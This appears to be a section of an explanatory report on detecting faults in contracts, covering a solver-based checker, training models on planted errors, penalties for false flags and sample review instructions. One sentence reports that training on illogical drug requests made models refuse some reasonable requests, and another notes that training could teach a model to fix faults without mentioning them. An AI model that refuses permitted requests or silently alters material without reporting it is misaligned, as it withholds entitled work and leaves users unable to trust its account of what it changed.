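ContractCheck finds conflicts in contracts, such as a deadline for paying damages that falls two weeks after the claim has expired. A person first translates the contract into standard blocks of structured English. ContractCheck turns the blocks into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy all the formulas at once. If no such values exist, ContractCheck identifies the blocks that conflict. It can also check whether the parties could carry out each obligation and the contract as a whole.

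For the supply contract, the formulas "payment period = 13" and "payment period = 30" cannot both be true, so a solver would find the conflict. But it would find no conflict if the translator recorded only that payment is due by day 13 and interest starts on day 31, because a contract can allow 17 days of late payment without interest, even if these parties did not intend that. A translator who assumed that "13" was a slip and wrote 30 would remove the fault before the solver ran.

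Khoja and colleagues translated their contracts by hand, which takes skilled work. The method suits deadlines, prices and other terms that people can state precisely. It would not flag the parking sentence, which contradicts nothing.

### Training models to report

Developers can also train models on documents with planted faults. He et al. used GPT-4o to insert errors in financial documents and trained Qwen3-14B to find them. Its overall F1 rose from 43.2% to 53.9%. F1 rose from 29.2% to 51.1% for statements that contradicted each other, but only from 25.5% to 29.4% for conflicting clauses. The model did about as well as before on other financial tasks.

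The training and test errors came from the same process, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with GPT-4o's errors, which may look different from real mistakes.

Planting faults gives trainers a reliable answer key. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a Japanese legal model whose developers planted one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for only one party, in 322 sound clauses. They used 26 kinds of problem and specified three points a review should make about each, so the answers did not depend on another model's judgement. A model trained this way may still learn to spot only the kinds of problem its trainers planted.

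Training can also teach a model to point out problems, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' work on clarifying questions and in the work on illogical drug requests. Because the drug training also made models refuse some reasonable requests, the training data should include sound requests and documents too. Training on garbled instructions paired with ordinary answers could instead teach a model to correct faults without mentioning them.

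A reward for flags should also include a penalty for false ones. Suppose a correct flag earns 1 point, a false flag costs c points, and silence earns nothing. If the model thinks a clause is faulty with probability p, flagging it is worthwhile on average when:

> p − c × (1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of c = 1, the model should flag a clause only if it is more than 50% likely to be faulty. With c = 0.1, that threshold drops to about 9%. The lower penalty suits a lawyer's final check, where a missed fault can be expensive, and the higher one suits an assistant that interrupts people while they write. None of the training studies above tested this rule on contracts.

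### What to specify

A user can avoid many problems by stating what the model should do with a fault. The right instruction depends on who will rely on the reply and what a mistake would cost:

| Job | Instruction | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Replying to a misspelt customer message | Correct obvious typos silently, but ask if two readings would need different answers | The customer, who can object |
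| Summarising the supply contract | Report the terms as written, and mention any fault that affects money, dates or liability | The manager, who asks a lawyer about anything flagged |
| Checking the contract before signature | List every fault with exact quotations, and change nothing | A lawyer with the original contract |
| Suggesting an antibiotic for Mr Hale | Begin with any conflict over allergies, drugs or the patient's identity | The doctor, before prescribing |

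For the final check of the supply contract, the instruction could read:

> Do not correct the contract. List every contradiction, wrong reference, undefined term and passage that seems out of place. For each one, quote the exact words and any clause they conflict with, explain the effect, and say how sure you are. If a category has no faults, say so.

The last sentence gives the model an acceptable way to report that a contract is sound.

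The person who checks the list also needs to know how many faults the model misses. Reading a sample of the clauses it did not flag is a weak test when faults are rare. In the example with 20 faults, 2 remain among 884 unflagged clauses, and a random sample of 100 would have only about a 21% chance of including at least one fault.

Planting known faults in a copy of the contract is more informative. If the model finds 18 out of 20, its recall for faults of that kind is probably between 70% and 97%. The planted faults should resemble the ones that matter most, because a model that finds 18 wrong cross-references may still miss a misplaced exception.
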